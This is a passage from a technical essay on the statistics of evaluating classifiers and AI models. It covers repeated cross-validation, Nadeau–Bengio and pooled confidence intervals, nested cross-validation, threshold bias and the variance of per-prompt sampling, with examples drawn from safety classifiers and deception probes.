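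The AUROC is an exception. Both scores in a pair should come from the same classifier, so k-fold validation compares only pairs whose members share a fold. The deception dataset has $84 \times 203 = 17{,}052$ pairs of honest and deceptive dialogues. One five-fold run compares about 3,400 of them, and one tenfold run about 1,700. Chance determines which pairs share a fold, and this adds split noise that grows with the number of folds and is worse when one class is rare. In the simulation, five folds gave a less variable AUROC than ten at every sample size. Repetition reduces this noise because each new partition brings new pairs together. O'Connell and Speiser also discuss a paired version that divides each class into $k$ folds and holds out every combination of one positive and one negative fold. It compares every pair once but requires $k^2$ fits.

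### How large the gains were in experiments

Eve and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated splitting. They took large datasets, set most of each aside to measure every trained model's true performance, and treated the small remainder as all the data available. They split this remainder repeatedly by the Monte Carlo method, using a fifth of it for testing in most experiments. They expressed the benefit as the "sample gain", the factor by which a single hold-out's test set would have to grow to match the precision of the repeated splits. A sample gain of 4 means that repeated splitting halves the standard error.

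In a simulated regression task with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 independent runs, the gain after 200 splits was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for an ensemble of randomised trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for ridge regression on randomly generated features. On real data, the team trained image networks on microscope images of lymph nodes and fine-tuned language models on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, and gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. In a further set of runs on the lymph node images, the gains for accuracy ranged from 5.5 to 16.1, though such estimates are noisy. The gains were almost always still rising after five splits, where people often stop because five test parts of 20% add up to the whole dataset.

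The different gains have a common explanation. Two random test sets, each with a share $t$ of the data, have on average a share $t$ of their items in common. Let $\rho_e$ be the correlation between the errors that two separately trained models make on the same items. The scores of two splits then have a correlation of about $\omega = t\rho_e$, which Eve and colleagues call the redundancy. The usual formula for the variance of an average of $K$ equally correlated scores gives

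$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}.$$

If all models make the same errors, $\rho_e = 1$ and $\omega = 0.2$. The formula gives a gain of 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200, with a limit of 5. The measured gains for ridge regression were 4.1 and 4.8. More splits cannot raise its gain beyond that limit, because the average already amounts to a test on all the data. For random features, a gain of 15 implies that the errors of two fits have a correlation of only about 0.3.

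Developers can also estimate the redundancy early, after three splits, from the items that two of the splits both tested. In a preregistered test with 243 simulated set-ups, no run with a redundancy in the top third reached a gain of 10 after 20 splits. A low redundancy was less informative, as about a third of the runs in the bottom third reached a gain of 7. Eve and colleagues therefore recommend treating a high redundancy as a reason to stop early, but not using the redundancy to forecast the gain. The estimate requires a score for each item, so it works for accuracy but not for the AUROC.

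The same idea is simpler to apply in repeated k-fold validation. Two repetitions test every prompt twice, so the developers can correlate the two columns of results. If the correlation is 0.9, even unlimited repetition would lower the standard error of a single k-fold run by only about 5%. In the table's unstable example, the correlation is 0.44, and unlimited repetition lowers the standard error by a third. This rough calculation ignores that prompts also help to train the classifiers that label other prompts.

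### A ranking that single splits get wrong

Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on 3,000 of the Yelp reviews. BERT had slightly higher average accuracy on the large set-aside part of the data, but it ranked first in only 24% of 50 runs that used a single split, and in at most 18% when the test sets were larger. XLM-RoBERTa usually did a little better but occasionally failed to learn, which pulled its average below BERT's. A single split usually contains no such failure, but the average over 20 splits included enough of them to put BERT first in 56% of runs.

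A single split mostly shows which model wins more often, while an average over many splits shows which has the higher mean. Even with 20 splits, the ranking was right only slightly more than half the time. The mean also may not be what a developer should care about. A developer who would notice and restart a failed training run should include that step in the training procedure, in which case XLM-RoBERTa might well come out ahead.

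### Why the two papers sound so different

O'Connell and Speiser seem to show that repetition adds little, while Eve and colleagues tell researchers to "split repeatedly". Much of the disagreement comes from their different baselines. Eve and colleagues start from a single hold-out that tests a fifth of the data, and O'Connell and Speiser's formula starts from one complete k-fold run. In the table above, one five-fold run already has a gain of 5 over the hold-out for both classifiers. Unlimited repetition leaves the gain at 5 for the stable classifier and raises it to about 11 for the unstable one. Ridge regression's gain of nearly 5 is therefore roughly what one five-fold run would have given. Eve and colleagues report that repeated k-fold validation gave results comparable to their Monte Carlo splits.

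They also treat randomness in training differently. The small neural network and the random features draw new random weights or features at every fit, and repeated splitting averages over this randomness. O'Connell and Speiser exclude it. This affects their advice, which under certain conditions is to use a fixed amount of computing for one run with as many folds as possible. For the table's unstable classifier, a single 50-fold run would test each prompt once and have a standard error of 0.95 points, compared with 0.67 for ten five-fold runs with the same number of fits. Errors can also be unstable because of the training data. In the preregistered simulations, most of the large gains came from single decision trees, whose structure can change a lot when the training data change slightly.

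The third difference is in what is being estimated, and it limits what a gain of 15 means. Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true performance from its test score before they compute variances. The gain therefore describes how precisely the score measures the average true performance of the models trained in that run. It leaves out training instability, which O'Connell and Speiser's sampling variance includes. All the models trained on one small dataset share its peculiarities, so re-splitting it can't show how models trained on other data would have performed. According to Eve and colleagues, the covariance between split scores is typically ten to a thousand times larger before the subtraction than after it.

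In the earlier example with a training instability of 2 points, a single hold-out had a standard error of 2.9 points for $\bar{A}_n$. Repeated k-fold validation uses all 1,000 prompts equally for training, which lowers the variance from training by about a fifth if the effects of individual prompts add up. If the errors from training and testing are also uncorrelated, the standard error is at least $\sqrt{0.63^2 + 0.8 \times 2^2} \approx 1.9$ points. Repeated k-fold validation therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at most 2.4, compared with 11 in the calculation without training instability.

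### Does a steadier score come closer to the truth?

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel argued in 2012 that repeated cross-validation is not useful for estimating how well a particular model will perform. With more repetitions, the score converges to $\mu_k(D)$, the average over all partitions of one dataset. But $\mu_k(D)$ is not useful in itself, and it is not guaranteed to be close to the accuracy of the final model or to the average accuracy over training sets.

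They tested this on nine public datasets of 3,196 to 48,842 items, using decision trees and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. From each dataset they drew a sample of 200 or 1,000 items and ran tenfold validation on it 1, 10 or 30 times. They then compared the score with the accuracy of a model trained on the whole sample and tested on the rest of the dataset.

With samples of 200, the average gap between score and true accuracy over the 18 cases was 3.6 percentage points for one run, 2.9 for ten and 2.9 for thirty. With samples of 1,000, the gap was 1.27, 1.13 and 1.15 points. Going from one run to ten reduced the gap a little, but going from ten to thirty did not reduce it further. Having only 200 test items would by itself leave an average gap of about 2.0 points. Some of the rest is bias, because the scores were more often too low than too high. Intervals computed from the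 repeated scores also became much too narrow.

These results agree with O'Connell and Speiser's formula, in which the gap should shrink by the split noise and then stop shrinking. The formula also corrects the objection on one point. For a given dataset, the error from the choice of partition averages to zero, so for any target $T$ that does not depend on the partition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{A}_{k,R} - T)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_k(D) - T)^2\big] + \frac{\text{split noise}}{R}.$$

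This holds for the accuracy of the final model as well as for the average over training sets. Repetition therefore brings the score closer to both on average, or at worst makes no difference. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel are right that the remaining error is often the larger part and that a stable score does not show how large that error is.

Eve and colleagues' results suggest that repetition should have helped the decision trees more than naive Bayes, but with one sample per dataset, the experiment is too small to show whether it did. With samples of 200, ten repetitions reduced the average gap by 0.9 points for the trees and 0.4 for naive Bayes. The larger reduction for the trees depends on one dataset of handwritten digits, where their gap fell from 12.1 to 7.3 points. Without that dataset, the average reduction for the trees was also only 0.4 points.

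The deception probe scored 0.9365 against a minimum of 0.94, and a different five-fold partition might have put it above the minimum. Averaging over ten partitions would have made the result depend much less on how the dialogues happened to be split. The standard error of about 0.014 would hardly change, because repetition adds no new dialogues.

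## Can the spread across folds serve as an error bar?

Ten repetitions of five-fold validation give the developers 50 fold scores. Dividing the standard deviation $s$ of these scores by $\sqrt{50}$, as one would with 50 independent measurements, gives an error bar that is too small. For the imaginary classifier that gets the same 900 of 1,000 prompts right whatever it trains on, $s$ is about 1.9 percentage points, so the division gives 0.27, while the true standard error is 0.95. A supposed 95% interval built from 0.27 would contain the true accuracy only about 42% of the time.

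More repetitions make the error bar less accurate. After 100 repetitions, the 500 scores have the same standard deviation as before, but the error bar falls to 0.085 points and coverage to about 14%. With further repetitions the interval shrinks toward zero, while the true standard error stays at 0.95.

Some people average the scores within each repetition and use the spread of the ten averages as the error bar. Here all ten averages are exactly 90%, so the error bar would be zero. O'Connell and Speiser explain that this spread estimates only the split noise of one partition. Under their conditions, that noise becomes negligible relative to the total variance as the dataset grows.

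The main problem in this example is that the repetitions keep testing the same prompts. Within one five-fold run, the test parts do not overlap. If training had no effect on the errors, the five scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ would give the correct 0.95, though an estimate from five numbers is very noisy. But even the spread within a single run can mislead, because real classifiers depend on their training data. Any two of the five share 600 of their 800 training prompts, and every prompt used to test one classifier is also used to train the other four.

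### Three covariances and a missing estimator

Let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier that did not train on prompt $i$ gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average of the $n$ results, $\bar e$, is the k-fold error rate. By symmetry, the variance of $\bar e$ depends on only three numbers: the variance $a_1$ of a single result, the covariance $a_2$ of two results from the same fold, and the covariance $a_3$ of two results from different folds. Bates and colleagues give the formula, which comes from Bengio and Grandvalet (2004):

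$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{a_1 + (n_{\text{test}} - 1)\,a_2 + (n - n_{\text{test}})\,a_3}{n},$$

where $n_{\text{test}}$ is the number of prompts in a fold.

With 1,000 prompts and five folds, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have weights of 0.001, 0.199 and 0.8. At 90% accuracy $a_1$ is 0.09, so the first term is 0.00009. If $a_2$ and $a_3$ are both 0.0001, a correlation of about 0.001 between two results, the other two terms together add 0.0001. This correlation is far too small to notice in 1,000 results, but it raises the standard error from 0.95 to 1.38 percentage points.

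It would be enough to estimate the three numbers, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator based on a single k-fold run is unbiased for $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$ under every data distribution. The reason is easiest to see for estimators built from squares and products of the results. There are three averages to work with, and their expected values are

- $a_1 + \mu^2$ for the average of $e_i^2$,
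- $a_2 + \mu^2$ for the average of $e_ie_j$ over pairs in the same fold,
- $a_3 + \mu^2$ for the average of $e_ie_j$ over pairs in different folds,

where $\mu$ is the expected error rate. To get the right amounts of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, we have to combine these averages with the weights in the variance formula. Those weights add up to 1, so the combination has an expected value of $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \mu^2$. (It is in fact just $\bar e^2$.) Weights that add up to zero would remove $\mu^2$, but they can only give differences such as $a_1 - a_2$. There are four unknowns and three averages.

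More repetitions supply more products, but each still combines $\mu^2$ with an unknown covariance. Estimating $\mu^2$ alone would require two results that share no data, which one can get by splitting the dataset in half and validating separately within each half. Bates and colleagues mention two older proposals of this type, but note that the resulting standard errors are typically much too large because every model trains on less than half of the data.

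The theorem leaves room for estimators that are nearly right under extra assumptions, and for procedures that do more than one k-fold run.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) kept the standard deviation of the scores and changed what one does with it. Suppose that $J$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

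The observed spread is too small by a factor of $1-\rho$ in the variance, since whatever the scores have in common does not show up as differences between them. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \mathbb{E}[s^2]\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\Big).$$

The data do not reveal $\rho$, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to $n_{\text{test}}/n$, the average share of items that two random test sets have in common. This turns $\rho/(1-\rho)$ into $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the estimated variance is

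$$s^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big).$$

In the example, this gives $1.9 \times \sqrt{1/50 + 200/800} \approx 0.99$ points, compared with 0.27 from the naive formula and a true value of 0.95. With unlimited repetitions the corrected figure falls only to 0.95.

The correction was designed for Monte Carlo splitting, where every pair of splits is related in the same way. Researchers have also applied it to repeated k-fold validation, where $J = kR$ and $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}} = 1/(k-1)$. There the pairs are not all related in the same way, because two folds from the same run have no test items in common. This makes little difference with ten repetitions of five-fold validation, since each score is paired with 4 scores from its own run and 45 from other runs. For a single five-fold run, however, the corrected standard error would be 1.42 points, 1.5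 times the true one.

O'Connell and Speiser work out when the correction is exact for Monte Carlo splits. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test shares. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of a single example's influence on the trained model's expected loss, and $\gamma_0$ the covariance between that influence and the example's own loss when it is tested. To first order, the correction is exact only if

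$$2p\gamma_0 = (q-p)\,\sigma_T^2.$$

With an 80/20 split this means $\gamma_0 = -0.375\,\sigma_T^2$, and there is no general reason for that to hold. An exception is a model scored by the same smooth loss it was trained to minimise, such as a logistic regression scored by log-loss. Both sides of the equation then go to zero as the dataset grows. Developers often train safety classifiers on log-loss but report accuracy, error rates or AUROC, so they cannot rely on this exception.

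The corrected standard error can be much too small. In the earlier case, retraining on fresh data moves the true accuracy by a standard deviation of 2 points. If $\gamma_0$ is zero, the repeated five-fold score then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.8 \times 2^2} \approx 2.0$ points as an estimate of $\bar{A}_n$, the average accuracy over training sets. The fold scores barely reflect this variation, because all 50 classifiers learned from the same 1,000 prompts. Their standard deviation rises only from 1.9 to 2.1 points, so the corrected standard error is 1.1 points and a 95% interval based on it covers $\bar{A}_n$ only about 71% of the time.

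The correction can also make the error bar too wide. For the hypothetical classifier whose errors on 200 prompts depend on the random seed, it gives a standard error of just over 1 point, while the true value after ten repetitions is 0.67. The correction can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, but that is much better than an error bar that shrinks with every repetition.

### A published interval from 15 folds

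Published papers do use the naive formula. In *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling*, for example, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a balanced dataset of 46,388 records to train a random forest to distinguish the circumstances of crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists from safe driving. They ran five-fold validation three times and reported an accuracy of 0.7570, a standard deviation of 0.0047 across the 15 folds, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.7545 to 0.7595.

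The half-width of that interval is 0.0025, about 2.06 times $0.0047/\sqrt{15} = 0.00121$. The usual multipliers are 1.96 for a normal distribution and 2.14 for a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which would give half-widths of 0.0024 and 0.0026. The interval therefore almost certainly comes from the naive formula, with some rounding or a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.

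The corrected standard error is

$$0.0047 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.0026,$$

and with the t multiplier the interval runs from 0.7513 to 0.7627, a little over twice the reported width.

The naive standard error of 0.0012 looks too small even without the correction. A finished classifier with this accuracy, tested once on all 46,388 records, would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.757 \times 0.243/46{,}388} \approx 0.0020$. Averaging three repetitions could reduce that only to the extent that forests trained on different folds make different errors, and reaching 0.0012 would require the errors to be almost independent from one repetition to the next.

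Roy and colleagues also take the small spread across folds as a sign of excellent stability. But test noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.0045 to 0.0050, depending on whether they validated on all the records or only on the 80% in their training set. A much less stable classifier with the same accuracy could have shown nearly the same spread. They made the safe records by altering crash records, so the records are not independent, and none of these intervals accounts for that.

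### Pooling the results for single items

Fold scores discard information, since a five-fold run on 1,000 prompts produces 1,000 separate results. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, build their interval from these. When each result is simply right or wrong, it is

$$\bar e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar e(1-\bar e)}{n}}.$$

This is the formula for a frozen model tested on all $n$ prompts, and in the example it again gives 0.95 points. Their contribution is to prove that it also works for k-fold validation if the data are independent and the training method is stable. Roughly, a method is stable if swapping one training example for another changes the loss on a test item very little, apart from any change that affects all test items equally. The mean square of the remaining change has to shrink faster than $1/n$.

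This does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet, partly because of the stability assumption and partly because the interval is meant to cover a different target, the average true error of the $k$ classifiers trained in that run. If an unlucky dataset makes all $k$ classifiers worse, the target shifts with the score, so the interval does not have to allow for that shift.

Bayle and colleagues tested the method on a particle physics dataset and a dataset of flight delays. They drew 500 training sets at each of several sizes between 700 and 11,000, and used random forests, neural networks and regularised linear models. Uncorrected intervals from repeated random splits covered the target much too rarely in every case. The Nadeau–Bengio version, the single hold-out and the pooled interval all had coverage near 95%, even with 700 examples. The pooled interval was the narrowest at every size in the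 two cases shown in detail. They compared each interval with the average true error of the models trained in that run, so the Nadeau–Bengio version's good coverage does not show that it allows for training instability.

In further experiments with less stable settings for the neural network and the random forest, the intervals for a single method's error remained reliable. But in tests of whether one method was better than another, every procedure except the hold-out exceeded its nominal 5% false-positive rate. Two classifiers usually agree on an item, so the difference between them has little ordinary noise, and instability accounts for a larger share of its variation. A developer who claims that a new classifier beats the old one should therefore worry more about instability than one who reports a single accuracy.

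Bates and colleagues call essentially the same interval "naïve" and show that it can be much too narrow. They simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

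The two results are compatible. Bates and colleagues point out that stability may fail with few examples or many features, and say it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to cases like theirs. A probe trained on a few hundred dialogues, with several thousand activations as features, looks more like their simulation than the particle physics data.

Larger samples do not always solve the problem if the target is $\bar{A}_n$. The pooled interval omits the variance that comes from training, and O'Connell and Speiser show that this part can shrink at the same rate as the rest of the variance. In their simulation with the Brier score, it made up 45% of the variance's leading term. An interval that accounts for only the other 55% has about 85% coverage instead of 95%, however large the dataset. The omitted part can also be negative, which makes the interval too wide.

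The pooled approach also works for repeated runs. The developers can average each prompt's ten results, then divide the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages by $\sqrt{1000}$. For the two imaginary classifiers this gives standard errors of 0.95 and 0.67 points, both correct. More repetitions do not shrink the standard error towards zero, because the number of prompts stays the same. But this is a calculation for two idealised cases, not a test of coverage, and like the single-run version, it leaves out training instability.

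### Nested cross-validation

For cases where the simple interval fails, Bates and colleagues developed nested cross-validation, which measures directly how far k-fold scores tend to be from the truth. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside. Run four-fold validation on the other 800 prompts to get an accuracy estimate $\hat{A}$.
2. Train a classifier $g$ on all 800 prompts and test it on the 200 set aside. Call this score $S$.
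3. Record the squared difference between $\hat{A}$ and $S$, and subtract an estimate of the test noise in $S$.
4. Do this for every fold and for many random partitions, and average the results.

The subtraction works because $S$ comes from prompts that played no part in computing $\hat{A}$ or in training $g$. Its error averages to zero given the other 800 prompts, so the cross term vanishes and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{A} - S)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{A} - A(g))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(S - A(g))^2\big].$$

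The last term is ordinary test noise, which the developers can estimate from the 200 results. Subtracting it leaves the mean squared error of a cross-validated score as an estimate of $A(g)$. The final interval uses the square root of that error in place of the standard error and corrects for the bias from training on less data.

Bates and colleagues target the accuracy of the classifier in hand, which may seem odd given their own result for linear regression. They explain that they can estimate the error for this target and know of no equivalent method for the average over training sets. The resulting interval is wider.

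In their experiments, nested cross-validation had roughly the intended coverage in many cases where the usual intervals missed two to three times as often as they should. But it takes a lot of computation. Each partition needs $k^2$ fits, which is 25 with five folds and 100 with ten. Step 3 also subtracts one noisy number from another, so the average needs many partitions to stabilize. Fifty partitions with ten folds would take 5,000 fits.

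### Choosing an interval

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They tested 13 kinds of interval on 19 regression and classification problems with tabular data, using seven learning algorithms and eight loss functions. They checked coverage separately for the error of the specific model and for the average error over training sets, because many researchers who propose intervals never state which of the two they mean to cover. They found proofs for practically usable methods in only two papers. One is by Bayle and colleagues, whose interval also performed very well in the benchmark.

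They add that the choice of target often makes little difference to the interval but can matter a lot for flexible learners such as random forests with many features. The benchmark does not cover fine-tuned language models, the AUROC, or data that are not independent.

Based on this evidence, I would choose as follows:

| Situation | Interval | Fits | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of prompts to spare for testing | Binomial interval from one hold-out | 1 | Accuracy of the tested classifier |
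| About 700 prompts or more, stable training | Pooled results of one k-fold run | 5–10 | Average accuracy of the classifiers in that run |
| Only the fold scores are available | Nadeau–Bengio correction | None extra | Roughly the same, within a factor of about two |
| A few hundred prompts or fewer, fast training | Nested cross-validation | Thousands | Accuracy of the final classifier |

The figure of 700 is the smallest size Bayle and colleagues tested, so I wouldn't treat it as a sharp boundary. The number of features and the strength of regularisation probably matter as much as the number of prompts.

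Each fit of a fine-tuned language model may take hours, so developers can realistically run only a hold-out or a single k-fold validation. If the dataset is also small, the pooled interval is the best they can practically compute, and they should say that it may be too narrow. A logistic regression on stored activations is fast enough to fit thousands of times. For the deception probe with 287 dialogues, nested cross-validation would have been feasible and would have given an interval for its accuracy. For probes trained by ridge regression, an algebraic shortcut gives the exact leave-one-out results with only as much computation as a few fits. In a test by Bayle and colleagues, the pooled interval also had close to the right coverage with these leave-one-out results.

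The AUROC needs its own formulas, and O'Connell and Speiser discuss two, by DeLong and colleagues (1988) and LeDell and colleagues (2015). Both treat the trained classifiers as given, so, like the pooled interval, they omit the variation between training sets, which matters when the target is the average over training sets.

A claim about a training method, such as "probes of this design reach 90% with 1,000 prompts", is the hardest to support from one dataset. O'Connell and Speiser describe a method by Cai and colleagues (2025) that repeats the entire validation on many randomly reweighted versions of the data, so the results reflect the variance from training. The method needs thousands of fits to keep its own random error small. If the developers can label a second, independent set of 1,000 prompts, training and testing on that set would give them a direct, if rough, check on how much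 the result depends on the data.

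## What can re-partitioning do when no model is trained?

Folds keep the prompts that train a classifier apart from the prompts that test it. Most AI evaluations test a frozen model, so dividing the prompts into folds does not change the average score.

### Why the average stays the same

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of a frozen model on $n$ prompts, and divide the prompts into $k$ folds $F_1, \dots, F_k$ of equal size $m = n/k$. The average of the fold means is

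$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F_j} s_i\Big) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \bar s,$$

because every prompt belongs to exactly one fold and $km = n$. It makes no difference which prompts share a fold, so every partition gives the same $\bar s$ and the split noise is zero. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 prompts right, the score is 90% with a standard error of 0.95 points, whether after one repetition or a thousand.

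When folds differ in size, the average of the fold means shifts a little between partitions because a prompt in a small fold counts for more. Weighting the folds by size removes the shift. The score can also change if the evaluator queries the model again for every repetition and the model answers partly at random. The new answers add information, but the evaluator could collect them without folds.

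Splitting the prompts into folds makes an AUROC estimate worse, because it compares harmful and harmless prompts only within the same fold. With a single frozen classifier, every pair is usable. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts there are 250,000 pairs, and averaging the AUROC over five folds would discard 200,000 of them.

### What the spread of the fold means measures

The fold means differ from each other even though their average is fixed. Let $S^2$ be the sample variance of the $n$ scores. Each fold is a random sample of $m$ scores without replacement, so its mean varies around $\bar s$ with variance $\frac{S^2}{m}\big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\big)$. The sample variance of the $k$ fold means divides their summed squared deviations by $k-1$, and its expected value is therefore

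$$\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{S^2}{m}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big) = \frac{S^2}{m}.$$

Dividing by $k$, as for the variance of any average of $k$ numbers, gives $S^2/n$. This is the square of the ordinary standard error.

So the spread is correct on average, but it is an imprecise estimate. With five folds of 200 prompts, about 95% of partitions would put the standard error between 0.3 and 1.6 points, when the correct value is 0.95. The direct formula uses all 1,000 results and is typically off by about 4%. Averaging the squared spread over many partitions would converge to $S^2/n$, which can be computed directly in one line of code.

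### When a frozen model is not quite frozen

Held-out folds become useful again as soon as somebody fits something to the evaluation data. A simple check is to ask whether a choice could have come out differently with other evaluation prompts. If so, the choice is part of the training procedure, even if the language model's weights never changed. Common cases are:

- A decision threshold that developers set by looking at the scores of the evaluation prompts.
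- A judge's prompt or calibration. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match human labels on 300 responses, its agreement on those 300 will be higher than on new ones. The same goes for a curve that converts the judge's scores into probabilities.
- A system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that precede a user's message, if a team tries several and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate.
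- A probe that developers train on some of the evaluation prompts.

Choosing the system prompt with the lowest measured attack success rate biases that rate downward. Suppose ten system prompts all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the team tests each on the same 1,000 attacks. If the results correlate at 0.5 between system prompts, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 9% on average. Choosing the prompt on some of the attacks and scoring it on the others removes this bias.

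### A threshold for a 1% false positive rate

Suppose a team has a trained classifier, 500 harmful prompts, and 500 harmless ones. They want a false positive rate of 1%, so they allow five false alarms. They set the threshold at the sixth-highest harmless score and flag everything above it, to catch as many harmful prompts as possible within that limit. They then report the results on the same 1,000 prompts.

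The reported false positive rate is exactly 1% because the threshold was chosen to make it so. If the prompts are independent and no scores are tied, a new harmless prompt is equally likely to land in any of the 501 gaps around the 500 ranked scores. Six of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the true rate averages $6/501$, or 1.2%. The true rate at any one threshold set this way is a draw from a Beta(6, 495) distribution, which has 95% of its probability between about 0.4% and 2.3%.

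The detection rate is a fair estimate for this threshold, since the harmful prompts were not used to set it. But the owners will present it as the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and it is too high for that. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, and the classifier truly detects 50% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, the owners will report about 52% on average. With only 100 harmless prompts and one allowed false positive, the true false positive rate averages 2% and the reported detection rate averages about 57%. The error can be larger for other score distributions. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* detected three times as many runs at a 2% false positive rate as at 1%.

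In five-fold validation, the owners would set the threshold on 400 harmless prompts, allowing four false alarms, and count the false alarms among the other 100. Averaged over all partitions, the held-out rate is $5/401$, or 1.25%, so the bias is nearly gone. But this average would be the same for any classifier and any 500 harmless prompts without tied scores, because the number of false alarms depends only on the ranking of the scores and the partition. Repeated k-fold validation here estimates the average result of this way of setting thresholds, which the owners could have calculated before collecting any data. They can't use it to find out whether their own threshold has a true rate of 0.5% or 2%.

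For that they need harmless prompts that they did not use to set the threshold. If they have none to spare, they can set a stricter threshold. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%, they could allow at most one false alarm in 500 harmless prompts.

### More answers per prompt

When no model is trained, the precision of an average score is estimated from the spread of scores across prompts. For scores of 0 and 1, the binomial formula gives the standard error. For fractional scores, the standard error is $S/\sqrt n$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of prompts. Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent, so related prompts need a clustered standard error.

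Miller splits the score on a prompt into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the average score that the model would get if it answered prompt $i$ endlessly often, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of a single answer, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the evaluator samples $K$ answers per prompt and averages their scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\Big).$$

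Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

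Sampling $K$ answers per prompt could reduce the variance of a safety evaluation's score by a factor of anywhere from 1 (no gain) to $K$. If 5% of prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, repeated answers don't reduce the variance. If every prompt has the same 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, ten answers per prompt reduce the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. A small pilot with a few answers per prompt would show which case is closer. As with repeated k-fold runs, the evaluator must average the results for each prompt before computing the standard error.

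If the model answers in a single token without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the second term. Miller advises against removing it by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. With true-or-false questions and the even spread above, a temperature of zero turns every $x_i$ into 0 or 1 and raises $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one answer at the normal temperature, but resampling can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also shift the average score.

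### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose attacks succeed on model A for 10% of 1,000 prompts and on model B for 8%. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of 1.28 points, so it could easily be chance. But both models faced the same prompts, and some prompts are harder to resist than others. Miller recommends taking the difference in scores on every prompt and computing the standard error of those differences:

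$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. At $r = 0.5$ the standard error falls to 0.91 points, and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarises Miller's paper, puts this correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular evaluations. At 0.3, the standard error in the example would be 1.07 points and the difference would just miss significance.

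Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of $x_A - x_B$ over prompts, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average answer variances, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the first factor is 7.85. Miller's worked example assumes no answer variance, evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, and gives a requirement of 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. It uses $\omega^2 = 1/9$, but its assumptions give $\omega^2 = 1/6 - 1/12 = 1/12$, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. With either value, an evaluation with 100 or 200 prompts will miss most differences of this size.

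### Intervals for small evaluations

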